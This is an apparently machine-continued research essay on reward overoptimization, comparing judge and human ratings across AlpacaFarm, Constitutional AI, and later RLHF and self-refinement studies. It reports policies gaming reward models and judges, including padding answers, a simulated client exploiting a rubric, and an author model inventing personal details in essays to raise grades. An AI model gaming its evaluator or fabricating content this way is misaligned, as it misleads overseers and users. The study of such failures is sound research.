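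A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers may not reveal much about where the peak is. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss are equally robust. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared five otherwise identical reward models, and the one with the highest test loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a model's implicit reward ranked pairs of answers and how good its summaries were.

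The proxies' scores were also unbounded numbers, so a higher score was always possible. Suppose instead that a pass/fail judge passes 10% of the starting policy's answers, and best-of-n picks at random among those that pass. Once n is large enough that at least one answer nearly always passes, drawing more changes nothing. The true KL distance cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, but the usual formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. A plot that uses the formula would therefore show a long plateau where no further optimization took place. Coarse grades may thus protect best-of-n from the worst of the decline but also lower its peak. The protection is weaker in reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to produce passing answers that the starting policy would almost never have written.

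Finally, the gold scorer gave a particular answer the same score every time, and the experimenters could use it as often as they liked. Human raters disagree with one another, and they may be swayed by the same padding or flattery as the judge, so their ratings could keep rising after a more careful reader would see a decline. Noise alone can also hide a peak. In the worked example above, the gold score drops from 1.00 to 0.95 between n = 147 and n = 1,000. If scores vary between answers with a standard deviation of 1, detecting that drop at two standard errors takes about 3,200 independently sampled answers at each setting, even with a perfect scorer. With one human rating per answer, and as much random error in each rating as real variation between answers, it takes about 6,400.

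## AlpacaFarm: human, simulated and GPT-4 preferences compared

Collecting human preferences can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, so a Stanford group built *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator in which language models stand in for people. To check that it behaved realistically, they ran the same optimizers on preferences from people and from models. The models are old now, but few comparisons test so directly whether optimizing for a model's preferences produces the same rise and fall in quality as optimizing for people's.

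### One pipeline, three sources of labels

Every policy started from LLaMA 7B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. This fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, a labeler picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. They then optimized against the reward model with best-of-n, PPO and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n answers. They measured quality by win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which a rater preferred the policy's answer to one from OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

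In the human condition, crowdworkers both labeled the training pairs and rated the results. The researchers picked 16 of 34 candidates, all of whom had agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. The training labels cost $3,000, and rating each policy cost another $242.

The simulated condition used a pool of 13 annotators: five prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for text-davinci-003. Two of the GPT-4 prompts told the model to prefer long or short answers. The researchers flipped 25% of the pool's training labels at random, but used its unflipped preferences to rate the policies. In the last condition, a single GPT-4 prompt was used both to label the training data and to rate the policies, with the sampling temperature at 0 to make its output as consistent as possible.

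With both human labels and the simulated pool, the win rate rose and then fell as the policies earned more reward. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of the planned 390 steps, and best-of-n did best at around n = 16. With GPT-4, the win rate did not fall, and the best of 1,024 answers did much better than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO.

The human curve has few points. The policies trained on human labels include PPO at 40, 80 and 200 steps, and best-of-n with n at 4, 16 and 128. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, two win rates must differ by almost 5 points to be two standard errors apart. The tables give almost the same human win rate for best-of-16 (51%) and best-of-1,024 (50.7%). If both labels are right, the win rate did not really fall between those settings. A labeling error seems more likely, since the list of answer lengths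 for human-trained policies stops at best-of-128.

The similar shapes may also have different causes. In the PPO run on human labels, answers shrank from an average of 683 characters at step 40 to 496 at step 200. The crowdworkers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, so shorter answers may explain part of the decline. In the simulated run, answers grew from 638 characters at step 20 to 863 at step 80.

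### Noisy labels as the cause of the fall

The models agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers about as often as a held-out crowdworker did. The held-out crowdworker agreed 66% of the time, the unflipped pool 65%, and the best GPT-4 prompt 68%.

The sources differed much more in consistency. Dubois and colleagues measured each source's variance as how often one of its labels disagreed with the majority of three others.

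| Source of labels | Variance |
|---|---|
| People | 0.35 |
| Simulated pool, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |
| Simulated pool, no flips | 0.26 |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.1 |

The researchers hypothesize that inconsistent labels degrade the reward model, which makes it easier to overoptimize, and that a reward model can easily learn GPT-4's consistent preferences. In the paper, they say the variability in labels is "partly" responsible for the fall. In their October 2023 slides, they say without qualification that noisy human feedback leads to overoptimization.

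An ablation supports the hypothesis. The researchers trained reward models on labels from GPT-4 and from the pool, with and without 25% of the labels flipped, and ran best-of-n against each. Without flips, win rates kept rising as n grew with either source. With flips, win rates eventually fell, most strongly with the pool. Of the flip rates tested (0, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that caused overoptimization. Within each comparison the rater stayed the same and only the training labels changed, so this is good evidence that label noise can cause win rates to fall.

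Flipping a quarter of a perfectly consistent labeler's labels would give it a variance of about 0.33 on this measure, close to the crowdworkers' 0.35. The unflipped pool, with a variance of 0.26, produced no fall. But the researchers chose 25% because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced a fall, so the resemblance between the simulated and human curves is partly a result of that choice.

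Random flips can do this because they affect the labels the reward model is trained on, whereas independent noise in a proxy's scores can't make best-of-n worse than no selection. With a flip rate of 25%, the better answer in a pair is still more likely to win, but its margin over 50% is halved. The reward model then needs at least four times as many labels to learn the preference equally well, so 10,000 labels are equivalent to at most 2,500 without the flips. Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 labels, which isn't far below that, though their models and data were different. A reward model trained on too little data will misjudge some kinds of answer, and those errors stay in place while the policy trains against it.

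*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* offers some evidence for this account, from experiments that used AlpacaFarm's instructions and the same scorer throughout. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, five reward models that differed only in their random seeds disagreed much more from the start of PPO. Optimizing their average score then increased the disagreement about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the policy was moving towards answers that some of the five overrated.

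Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss this kind of damage. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that flipping a moderate share of preference labels left reward models' accuracy about the same and mainly lowered their confidence. In an experiment outside language modeling, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared rewards learned from correct and from partly mislabeled preferences. The reward learned from mislabeled preferences was closer to the true reward on data like its training data, but further from it in situations that arose during reinforcement learning.

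However, noise is not the only cause, since the gold score also fell when Gao and colleagues used noise-free labels. Cleaner labels may only postpone the fall. Best-of-n in the GPT-4 condition stopped at n = 1,024, so the score could have peaked at a larger n.

Uniform flips are also a crude imitation of human disagreement, because people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out. Even so, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) adopted the 25% rate as more realistic than clean labels, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes random flipping as standard.

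Two labelers who shared the same preferences but each flipped 25% of their labels would agree only 62.5% of the time, near the bottom of the 60–75% range that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* gives for agreement between people. To agree 75% of the time, they would each have to flip only about 15% of their labels, which is below the 17.5% rate that caused no fall in the ablation.

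### Scoring a policy with the judge that trained it

The GPT-4 curve doesn't show whether the win rate would have fallen with human raters, because GPT-4 both chose the training labels and rated the results. If GPT-4 overrates answers that sound confident, a policy that learns to sound confident will win more often. The win rate can fall only because of the reward model's errors in predicting GPT-4's preferences, and consistent labels keep those errors small. We would therefore expect a steady rise whether or not the answers were getting better.

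In all three conditions, the labels and the ratings come from the same source, apart from the flips. This is fine when the source is people, because their preferences are the gold standard. But the three curves only compare how well a reward model can learn each source's preferences. They don't show how far GPT-4's preferences depart from people's once a policy is optimizing for GPT-4's.

There are reasons to expect simulated preferences to differ somewhat from human ones. Dubois and colleagues found that their simulated annotators favored whichever answer came first and answers from the annotator's own model. They could deal with the first bias by randomizing the order. *Preference Leakage* (2025) later found that judges favor "student" models trained on data from a model related to the judge, and that this bias is hard to detect, especially on subjective questions.

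Researchers still use the same judge to supply training preferences and to rate the trained policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a test in which GPT-4.1 nano did both for a small policy. The policy's win rate was 57.0% with ordinary PPO and 70.4% with the best version of the proposed method. The test was meant to ease concerns about the main experiments, where one reward model had both labeled the data and scored the policies, but it has the same problem because GPT-4.1 nano also filled both roles.

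### What people thought of the model-trained policies

Dubois and colleagues asked people to rate two policies trained with PPO on model preferences. The starting model's win rate was 44% when people judged and 37% when the simulated pool did.

| Source of training labels | Win rate with people | Win rate with the source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | Rises, then falls; best PPO policy 55% | The same ratings |
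| Simulated pool, 25% of labels flipped | 43%, at step 40 only | Rises, then falls; best PPO policy 47% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50%, at step 30 only | Rises without a fall |

The simulated pool's result should worry anyone who relies on a judge's own ratings. The pool rated the best PPO checkpoint, by its own measure, 10 points above the starting model. People rated that checkpoint about a point below the starting model, a difference well within the margin of error.

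GPT-4's labels did better, producing a policy that people rated about 6 points above the starting model. That gain is roughly two and a half standard errors if the errors are independent, and a little over half of the 11-point gain from human labels. The researchers describe a tradeoff in which a simulator that reproduces human noise is better for studying training methods, but a consistent annotator trains better models. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, though, because the pool also included models weaker than GPT-4. In a blog post, the researchers warn that the transfer from simulated preferences to human ratings "can be brittle".

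People rated each policy at only one checkpoint, so neither result shows how their preferences changed over training. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels had taken only 30 steps when it was rated. The run on human labels peaked between steps 40 and 80, so 30 steps may have been too few for a decline to begin. The 50% result would have been the same even if people had liked the policy less and less from step 50 onwards. Human ratings cost $242 per policy, so rating three later checkpoints would have cost about $730.

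Lee and colleagues also had people rate policies trained with a reward model that had learned from AI labels. People preferred these policies' summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. This gap is smaller than the 5 points between GPT-4's labels and human labels in AlpacaFarm, but these ratings also cover only the final policies, so they don't show how human preference changed as optimization increased.

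The crowdworkers' ratings have weaknesses too. They favored longer answers and preferred answers with lists 69% of the time, and the simulated pool had similar preferences. When asked who made Berlin, the starting model answered "the German people", while the policy trained on human labels wrote a full paragraph of history that falsely described Otto von Bismarck as the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether training had made the policies more accurate, so even a rising human win rate might partly reflect style.

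In every condition, the optimizer worked against a reward model and never queried the labeler directly. This matters for the noise explanation because a reward model turns random mistakes in its training labels into lasting errors that a policy can exploit. A judge that grades answers during reinforcement learning gives a new verdict each time, so its random mistakes should mostly average out over many updates. Its consistent biases would remain, and a judge whose verdicts vary as little as the GPT-4 prompt's could still have many such biases.

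## Human ratings taken during training on AI feedback

In AlpacaFarm, people rated each policy trained on model feedback at only one checkpoint, so the study could not detect a later decline in ratings. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an older experiment at Anthropic, trained policies partly on a language model's judgments and had crowdworkers compare many checkpoints from each run. Its models are long out of date, but more recent human checks have been much smaller.

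### How Constitutional AI turned judgments into labels

Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why, and they wanted to train it without human labels for harmfulness. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered harmful prompts, criticized its own answers using a written principle, and rewrote them. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and used the result as the starting policy for the second stage, reinforcement learning.

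The starting policy wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate "feedback model" received the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one of 16 principles, drawn at random for each pair. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". To get the label, the researchers rescaled the feedback model's probabilities for the two options to add up to 1. If it gave A a probability of 0.12 and B 0.04, the label was 75% for A.

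A preference model (another name for a reward model) was then trained to reproduce these labels. For the label above, training pulls σ(r_A − r_B) towards 0.75, so the ideal gap between the two scores is log 3, or about 1.1. With a hard label, which gives A a probability of 1, the ideal gap is infinite. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated. In a second version, the feedback model reasoned before choosing, and its reasoning usually settled on one answer, which put its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues clamped these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, because policies trained without the clamp learned to give more extreme answers.

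The preference model trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people, so people supplied about 43% of the labels. Human ratings of harmlessness therefore test the feedback model, while human ratings of helpfulness mostly test how well the policy learned from people.

### What the crowdworkers' scores did late in training

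The crowdworkers wrote the human side of each conversation. At every turn they saw answers from two models and picked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending on the test. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 checkpoints, and converted them to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model is favored at odds of 10 to 1, and a gap of about 35 points means it wins 55% of the time.

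Each comparison involves two checkpoints, so the average checkpoint was in about 860 comparisons for helpfulness and 680 for harmlessness. If these were independent and evenly spread, a gap of two standard errors between two checkpoints' win rates against the same opponent would be about 5 points. The actual figure is probably larger, since one conversation could supply several comparisons.

Crowdworkers found the policies trained on AI feedback much more harmless than the starting policy and more harmless than policies trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues describe two late declines, both in the harmlessness scores of the human-label policies. One of these policies had trained only on helpfulness labels, and its score probably fell because it became more willing to help with dangerous requests.

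The decline of the other policy, which had trained on human labels for both qualities, is more instructive. The workers who labeled its training data chose the more harmless answer, so a flat "I can't answer that" often won. Workers who later compared checkpoints were told to prefer the more thoughtful answer if both were equally harmless. Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy had become increasingly evasive, which its preference model rewarded but the later raters disliked. Scores from a separate model, trained to predict people's harmfulness ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, support this explanation because they kept improving for the same policy.

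This came from a change in what the researchers asked people to judge, though it looks like ordinary overoptimization. The change also makes the comparison between the two kinds of label somewhat unfair to the human labels, which workers had produced under the old instructions.

#### Over-trained policies

Bai and colleagues report that policies trained on AI feedback can be over-trained. They call the result "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-trained policies could respond too harshly to harmful prompts, or add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers. One policy, asked whether white people are superior to other races, clearly said no, but then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

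The evidence for this decline is the researchers' own reading of the outputs, not the crowdworkers' scores. The researchers don't say at which training step the boilerplate appeared, or whether any of the 24 rated checkpoints produced it. They also judged most of their remedies, such as rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction, by reading outputs.

Crowdworkers could easily have missed the problem. A reassuring sentence seems harmless, even kind, in a single conversation, and becomes grating only when it appears in nearly all of them. People who are shown one pair of answers at a time are unlikely to notice that repetition.

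#### A follow-up with one broad principle

A follow-up experiment with larger models also used human ratings. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai et al., 2023) compared two 175-billion-parameter policies that started from the same partly trained helpful model. The first was trained on the usual harmlessness principles, and the second on a model's feedback about, roughly, what was best for humanity. Crowdworkers rated the second policy almost as helpful and harmless as the first.

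Kundu and colleagues plot harmlessness against helpfulness for successive checkpoints, and crowdworkers' ratings of helpfulness generally rose as training went on. But the helpfulness labels again came from people, so this rise doesn't show that a policy can train on a model's judgments for longer without getting worse.

### Agreement that fell during training

Recent human checks have mostly measured how often people agree with a judge, apart from ratings of essays revised against a judge and physicians' validation of judge panels in medicine. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured this agreement at several points while training a coach to talk with people who want to change their health habits. A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each of the coach's turns from 1 to 5 on three skills. The coach then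 trained with DPO on pairs of turns in which one did at least as well as the other on every skill and better on at least one, counting the expected effect on later turns. A simulated client trained on the same conversations to lower the coach's scores.

The judge's average score for the coach, measured against one fixed client, rose from 2.80 after the first of 13 rounds to 4.25 after the twelfth. To check the judge, a trained practitioner ranked the two candidate coach turns in each of 80 pairs, 20 each from rounds 3, 6, 9 and 12. The practitioner used the judge's rubric but didn't know which round a pair came from or which turn the judge preferred.

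| Round | Pairs on which practitioner and judge agreed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18 of 20 |
| 6 | 16 of 20 |
| 9 | 13 of 20 |
| 12 | 15 of 20 |
| All | 62 of 80 (77.5%) |

Agreement may have fallen because the coach was learning to do things that the judge preferred but the practitioner didn't value. Long and colleagues suggest instead that, as the coach improved, both candidates became competent and the differences between them became too subtle for reliable agreement.

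Their data give this explanation little support. If narrow differences caused the disagreement, the practitioner should have agreed more often on pairs with a large gap between the judge's scores. But the practitioner agreed on 31 of the 40 pairs with the largest gaps and 31 of the other 40. This is a weak test, because all 80 pairs came from the top of the judge's list, so even the smaller gaps were fairly large.

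The fall in agreement may also be chance. Even if the true agreement rate never changed, two sets of 20 pairs would differ by as much as rounds 3 and 9 do about one time in eight. The practitioner only compared pairs of turns by the same version of the coach, so the comparisons can't show whether the round 12 coach was better than the round 3 coach, which a quality curve would need to show.

The simulated client is a clearer case of exploitation. The judge's rubric keeps two of the coach's three scores low when the client is emotional. Over eight rounds, the share of conversation turns in which the judge classed the client as emotional rose from 13.5% to 82.5% when the client was talking to the original coach. Emotional clients may well be harder to coach, but Long and colleagues also describe such turns as the client's easiest way to lower the scores under the rubric.

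### A decline that GPT-4 scored as an improvement

People can also compare a finished policy with the model it started from. This can show whether the policy ended up worse than it began, but it can't locate a peak. One of the proxies in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) was an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on preference pairs. A policy of about the same size trained against it with GRPO, and the policy's reward and answer length rose together. By step 60, the answers had reached the maximum of 1,024 tokens and the reward had levelled off.

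GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5, and so did four of the researchers, on a sample of 150 prompts with the models' names hidden.

| Policy | Average length | GPT-4's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 194 words | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| After training against the reward model | 710 words | 3.99 | 2.55 |

GPT-4 gave this policy the highest average score of any the researchers trained, but people rated it well below the starting model. Anyone using GPT-4 as the gold standard would have concluded that training had worked. GPT-4 probably scored the policy highly because GPT-4 and the reward model both favored long answers.

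The human scores also have problems. The raters were comparing this reward model with one they had built themselves, and hiding the names wouldn't disguise answers nearly four times as long as the starting model's. Some published totals are also inconsistent. The long-winded policy's overall win rate in the human rankings is 14.76%, higher than its rate on any of the three datasets that make up the total. But its average score was lower than the starting model's on all three, so the direction of the result seems fairly reliable.

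The proxy was a reward model, so this is evidence about how well GPT-4 substitutes for human raters, not about what happens when a policy trains against GPT-4.

### Why pooled agreement cannot show a curve

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, collected human ratings from across a training run but pooled them. Their method subtracts a reward model's score for a reference answer from its score for the policy's answer, then applies a logistic function to the difference. The reward therefore levels off near 1, and the policy gains little from pushing the raw score higher. In a PPO run without this reward shaping, the reward model's score kept rising after about 10,000 steps while the win rate, as judged by GPT-5-nano, gradually fell. With the shaping, the win rate kept improving.

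Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons between the policy and the reference model to check GPT-5-nano's judgments. They agreed with GPT-5-nano on 75.5% and 75.0% of the comparisons, and with each other on 78%. They preferred the policy in 70.0% and 71.5% of the comparisons, and GPT-5-nano preferred it in 68.5%.

The judge did well on average over the run. But the 200 comparisons were pooled across all the checkpoints, and they came only from the run in which the win rate never fell. Nobody checked whether people also saw a decline in the run without the logistic function.

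Figures like these could look just as good even in a run with a real decline. Suppose people and a judge each compare 100 early answers and 100 late answers with a reference.

| Answers | People prefer the policy | Judge prefers the policy | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 early | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| 100 late | 60 | 70 | 74 |
| All 200 | 70% | 70% | 74% |

In this invented example, people's preference for the policy falls by 20 points, and the judge's ratings show none of the drop. When early and late answers are pooled, the human and judge win rates are identical. The agreement rate is also the same for early and late answers, but the direction of the disagreements changes. Early on, people prefer the policy in 18 of the 26 disputed cases and the judge prefers it in 8. Later, people prefer it in 8 and the judge in 18.

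Long and colleagues reported agreement separately for each checkpoint, but that would therefore not be enough to reveal the decline. They would also need to report the win rate according to human raters at each checkpoint.

### How good ranking can coexist with inflated scores

A reward can rank outputs much as human raters do and still score them too high. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that generate slides and interactive web pages for teaching. The reward for web pages combines scores from judges that look at screenshots with an automated test of whether the page's controls work. On 128 pages, this reward averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human ratings averaged 0.25. The rank correlation between the two was 0.749, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

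Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. If a person gives four pages 0, 1, 2 and 3 out of 5 and a judge gives them 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the judge's average is 2.25 points higher. It isn't always clear which scale is wrong. The CogEvol team attributes the gap in its own data to a human rater who used low scores more often.

An inflated average has no direct effect on training with GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward of each group of answers. Inflation that varies between answers is dangerous because the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates most.

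The 128 pages can't show whether this happened, since they didn't come from successive points in a run. They were eight pages for each of eight prompts from each of two models, one small and weak, the other large and strong. Mixing the two models could make the judge's ranking look better for training purposes than it is. If people and the judge both put every page from the strong model above every page from the weak one, but their orderings of each model's pages were unrelated, the rank correlation would still be 0.75. The actual ratings were probably less neatly divided, but GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt from the same policy, so a correlation within those groups would be more informative.

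Scores from an earlier version of the CogEvol reward did become more inflated in one category, games. That version judged pages mainly from screenshots, and the policy learned to make games that looked good but didn't work. By the old reward, the average score for games fell by 9.7 points out of 100 during training. When the team rescored the same games with a reward that included the test of the controls, the fall was about 36 points. People tried pages from before and after the team fixed the reward, and found 6 of 24 unusable before the fix and 3 of 30 after. The lower rate is encouraging, but the prompts differed and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

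*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) reports the opposite bias in a judge used to measure how far policies had learned to please simulated users in harmful ways. Three of the researchers rated 150 responses. The judge's rank correlation with them was 0.831, slightly higher than their correlation with one another (0.822), but in two of the three settings it rated the responses as less harmful than they did. Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the judge is suitable for tracking changes during training but not for measuring absolute levels of harm. This is reasonable as long as the judge underrates harm by the same amount throughout training. If policies learn to phrase harmful advice in ways the judge misses, the measured changes will be wrong too.

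### How many ratings a curve needs

Suppose people compare each checkpoint's answers with those of a fixed opponent, and the true win rate falls from 55% to 50% between two checkpoints. Each rating has a variance of about 0.25, so with n independent ratings per checkpoint, the difference between the two measured win rates has a standard error of about √(0.5/n).

For a fall of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, n must be 2² × 0.5/0.05² = 800. This isn't enough for a reliable test, though. The measured fall will be smaller than the true one about half the time, so an experiment with 800 ratings per checkpoint would miss a real five-point fall about as often as it found one. The usual standard is to find a real effect 80% of the time with a 5% risk of a false alarm, which replaces the 2 with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8:

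n = 2.8² × 0.5/0.05² ≈ 1,570 ratings per checkpoint

The same formula gives the smallest fall in win rate that smaller samples could reliably detect. Most of the experiments in this table did not measure win rates at separate checkpoints, so the figures show the fall that the same number of ratings could have detected if they had.

| Ratings per checkpoint | Experiment with about this many | Smallest fall found 80% of the time |
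|---|---|---|
| 20 | Long and colleagues, pairs per round | 44 points |
| 150 | Li and colleagues, prompts | 16 points |
| 200 | Fu and colleagues, all checkpoints combined | 14 points |
| 680 | Bai and colleagues, average for harmlessness | 8 points |
| 805 | AlpacaFarm | 7 points |
| 1,570 | None of these | 5 points |

The required number of ratings falls somewhat if the true win rate is far from 50%. Detecting a drop from 70% to 65% takes about 1,370 ratings per checkpoint. Random mistakes by raters increase the number by much more. If raters reversed a quarter of their choices, as in AlpacaFarm's flipped training labels, detecting the five-point fall would take about 6,300 ratings per checkpoint.

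Comparing the two checkpoints directly takes fewer ratings. If the earlier checkpoint beats the fixed opponent 55% of the time and the later one 50%, the standard model behind Elo scores predicts that the later one will win 45% of direct comparisons between them. Telling 45% from 50% takes about 780 ratings in total, a quarter of the 3,140 needed to compare two separate win rates.

Either design assumes that the researchers already know which two checkpoints to compare. If they rate ten checkpoints and treat the highest as the peak, some of its lead will be luck. With 150 ratings each and no real differences between checkpoints, the best of ten would look about 6 points better than it is, and the curve would seem to fall after it. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of ratings to choose the likely peak and a new set to test whether later checkpoints are worse.

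These human ratings are not very expensive by the standards of model training. At AlpacaFarm's price of about 30 cents a rating, collecting 1,570 ratings at each of ten checkpoints would cost about $4,700, and directly comparing two chosen checkpoints would cost about $235.

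## Essays and prompts revised against a judge without retraining

A judge can also influence a model without changing its weights. The model writes a draft, reads the judge's comments and grade, and revises. Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when the grades keep rising but the text stagnates or gets worse. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* by having people grade every draft, unlike in the experiments that collected human ratings during weight training.

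### Five revisions, graded by people

The researchers started with 23 personal essays that students wrote for college applications. One model served as both judge and author. As judge, it graded an essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, then gave an overall grade and suggested improvements. As author, it rewrote the essay in response. After five rounds, each essay had six drafts, including the original.

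The author and the judge could each see either one or three previous rounds of the exchange, which made four settings. Each setting had 23 essays, for a total of 92 trajectories with GPT-3.5 and 92 with GPT-4.

For the gold standard, Pan and colleagues hired 23 annotators, all native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. Three of them graded each essay using the judge's rubric. No annotator saw two essays from the same trajectory, so nobody could reward a draft for improving on the previous one.

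GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar grades. As the essays were revised, GPT-3.5's grades rose and then levelled off, while the annotators' grades fell in the last round. The annotators saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Their grades for depth, details and style either stopped rising after one revision or fell in the last few.

The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Its grades were still higher than people's, but the human grades rose in the later drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. The grading scale could also be part of the reason, because in the one GPT-4 trajectory they publish, the judge gave the third revision 10 for everything, and its grades could not rise after that.

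That trajectory also shows a problem that human graders could easily miss. The original was a short essay about happiness. After repeated feedback from the judge to add personal examples, the author invented a lonely semester at college, then a cheerful friend called Lisa who worked as a lawyer. A real applicant who submitted this would be lying, but the rubric gives credit for vivid detail whether or not it is true. An annotator who saw only the finished essay could not have known that these details were invented.

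### The same judge without the history

The most important control was an "offline" judge, the same model grading one essay at a time without the earlier exchange. Its grades had no influence on the revisions. For the GPT-3.5 essays, these grades stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation depended on the earlier exchange in the judge's context and can't be explained by GPT-3.5's grading preferences alone.

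This fits poorly with the explanation that Pan and colleagues favor. They suspect that the author and judge are susceptible to the same shortcuts because they are the same model, so the essays drift towards text that both misjudge. But the offline judge was also the same model, so it should have overrated those essays too. It seems more likely that the online judge's standard shifted during the exchange. If so, this differs from the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the proxy gave an answer the same score every time.

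The published GPT-3.5 trajectory gives some idea of what the judge was rewarding. The student had written about learning to lead a choral speaking team.

| Draft | Main change | Judge's average grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 5.8 |
| Revision 1 | Paraphrased throughout | 7.6 |
| Revision 2 | Opening reworded, two general sentences about leadership added | 8.6 |
| Revision 3 | None | 8.0 |
| Revision 4 | Two more sentences about leadership | 8.6 |
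| Revision 5 | One more sentence about leadership | 8.0 |

The judge first complained that the essay lacked vivid sensory descriptions. After a paraphrase that added no new events, it praised the essay's "vivid sensory descriptions" and raised the grade for details from 5 to 8. Then it lowered that grade from 9 to 7 for a draft identical to the one before. Single grades are clearly noisy, so only the averages over many essays mean much. (The averages in the table cover five criteria, because the judge also graded originality. The published rubric has no such item, which raises some doubt about whether the judge and the annotators always used the same one.)

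#### Does sharing the history matter?

With GPT-3.5, the gap between the judge's ratings and human ratings was clear when the author and judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they were given different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues conclude that shared context matters more than context length.

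The reason is unclear. A judge that saw three rounds, paired with an author that saw one, showed less inflation than the judge in the one-round shared setting, so the amount of history doesn't explain the result. Using the same model as both author and judge doesn't explain it either, since every setting did that.

The effect may also be less certain than it looks. Each setting had 23 essays per round, each with three ratings. If a single rating has a random error of 1.5 points, the change in the average human grade between two rounds has a standard error of about 0.26, so changes of less than half a point would be hard to detect. Finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another also doesn't prove that the two gaps differ, which would take a direct test of the difference.

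Later studies of shared context have mixed results. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. A review in a fresh session had a higher F1 score (28.6%) than a second review in the session that produced the work (21.7%). F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the fresh review.

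In Farrag's *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026), reviewers caught 87.5% of the faults visible in a design document when they had read the conversation behind it, and 88.4% when they hadn't. The conversation did help them notice decisions that the document had left out. Both studies measured fault-finding, though, and a judge could find just as many faults and still grade more generously.

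*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that showing judges context from other agents raised some judges' ratings of an identical answer and lowered others'. GPT-3.5's upward drift may therefore not carry over to other judges.

### How soon the gains stopped

On three of the four criteria, human raters saw lasting improvement from at most one of GPT-3.5's revisions. If its later grades on those criteria rose because of misjudgment, exploitation of the judge had begun by the second revision. It may have begun with the first, which the judge could also have overrated.

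The onset is very early when counted in revisions, but a revision is not comparable to a training step, because the author can rewrite every sentence of an essay in one round. Pan and colleagues didn't update any weights or measure KL distance, so their result can't be plotted on the same axis as a best-of-n or PPO curve, and it doesn't predict when overoptimization would begin under reinforcement learning.

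It is also unclear whether optimizing against the judge caused the late decline, because the experiment had no condition in which GPT-3.5 rewrote an essay five times without feedback. Repeated rewriting alone might make an essay worse, especially since the model's prompt required real edits every time, whether or not the draft needed them.

A recent experiment has this control, but no human ratings of the revised work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven current models wrote data science projects and revised them twice. Every model also graded projects, seeing only the current version of each. The average score from models other than the writer rose from 58% to 73%. When writers had the same extra time and tool calls but no feedback, it rose to 65%. Nearly half of the apparent benefit of feedback came from being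 able to keep working.

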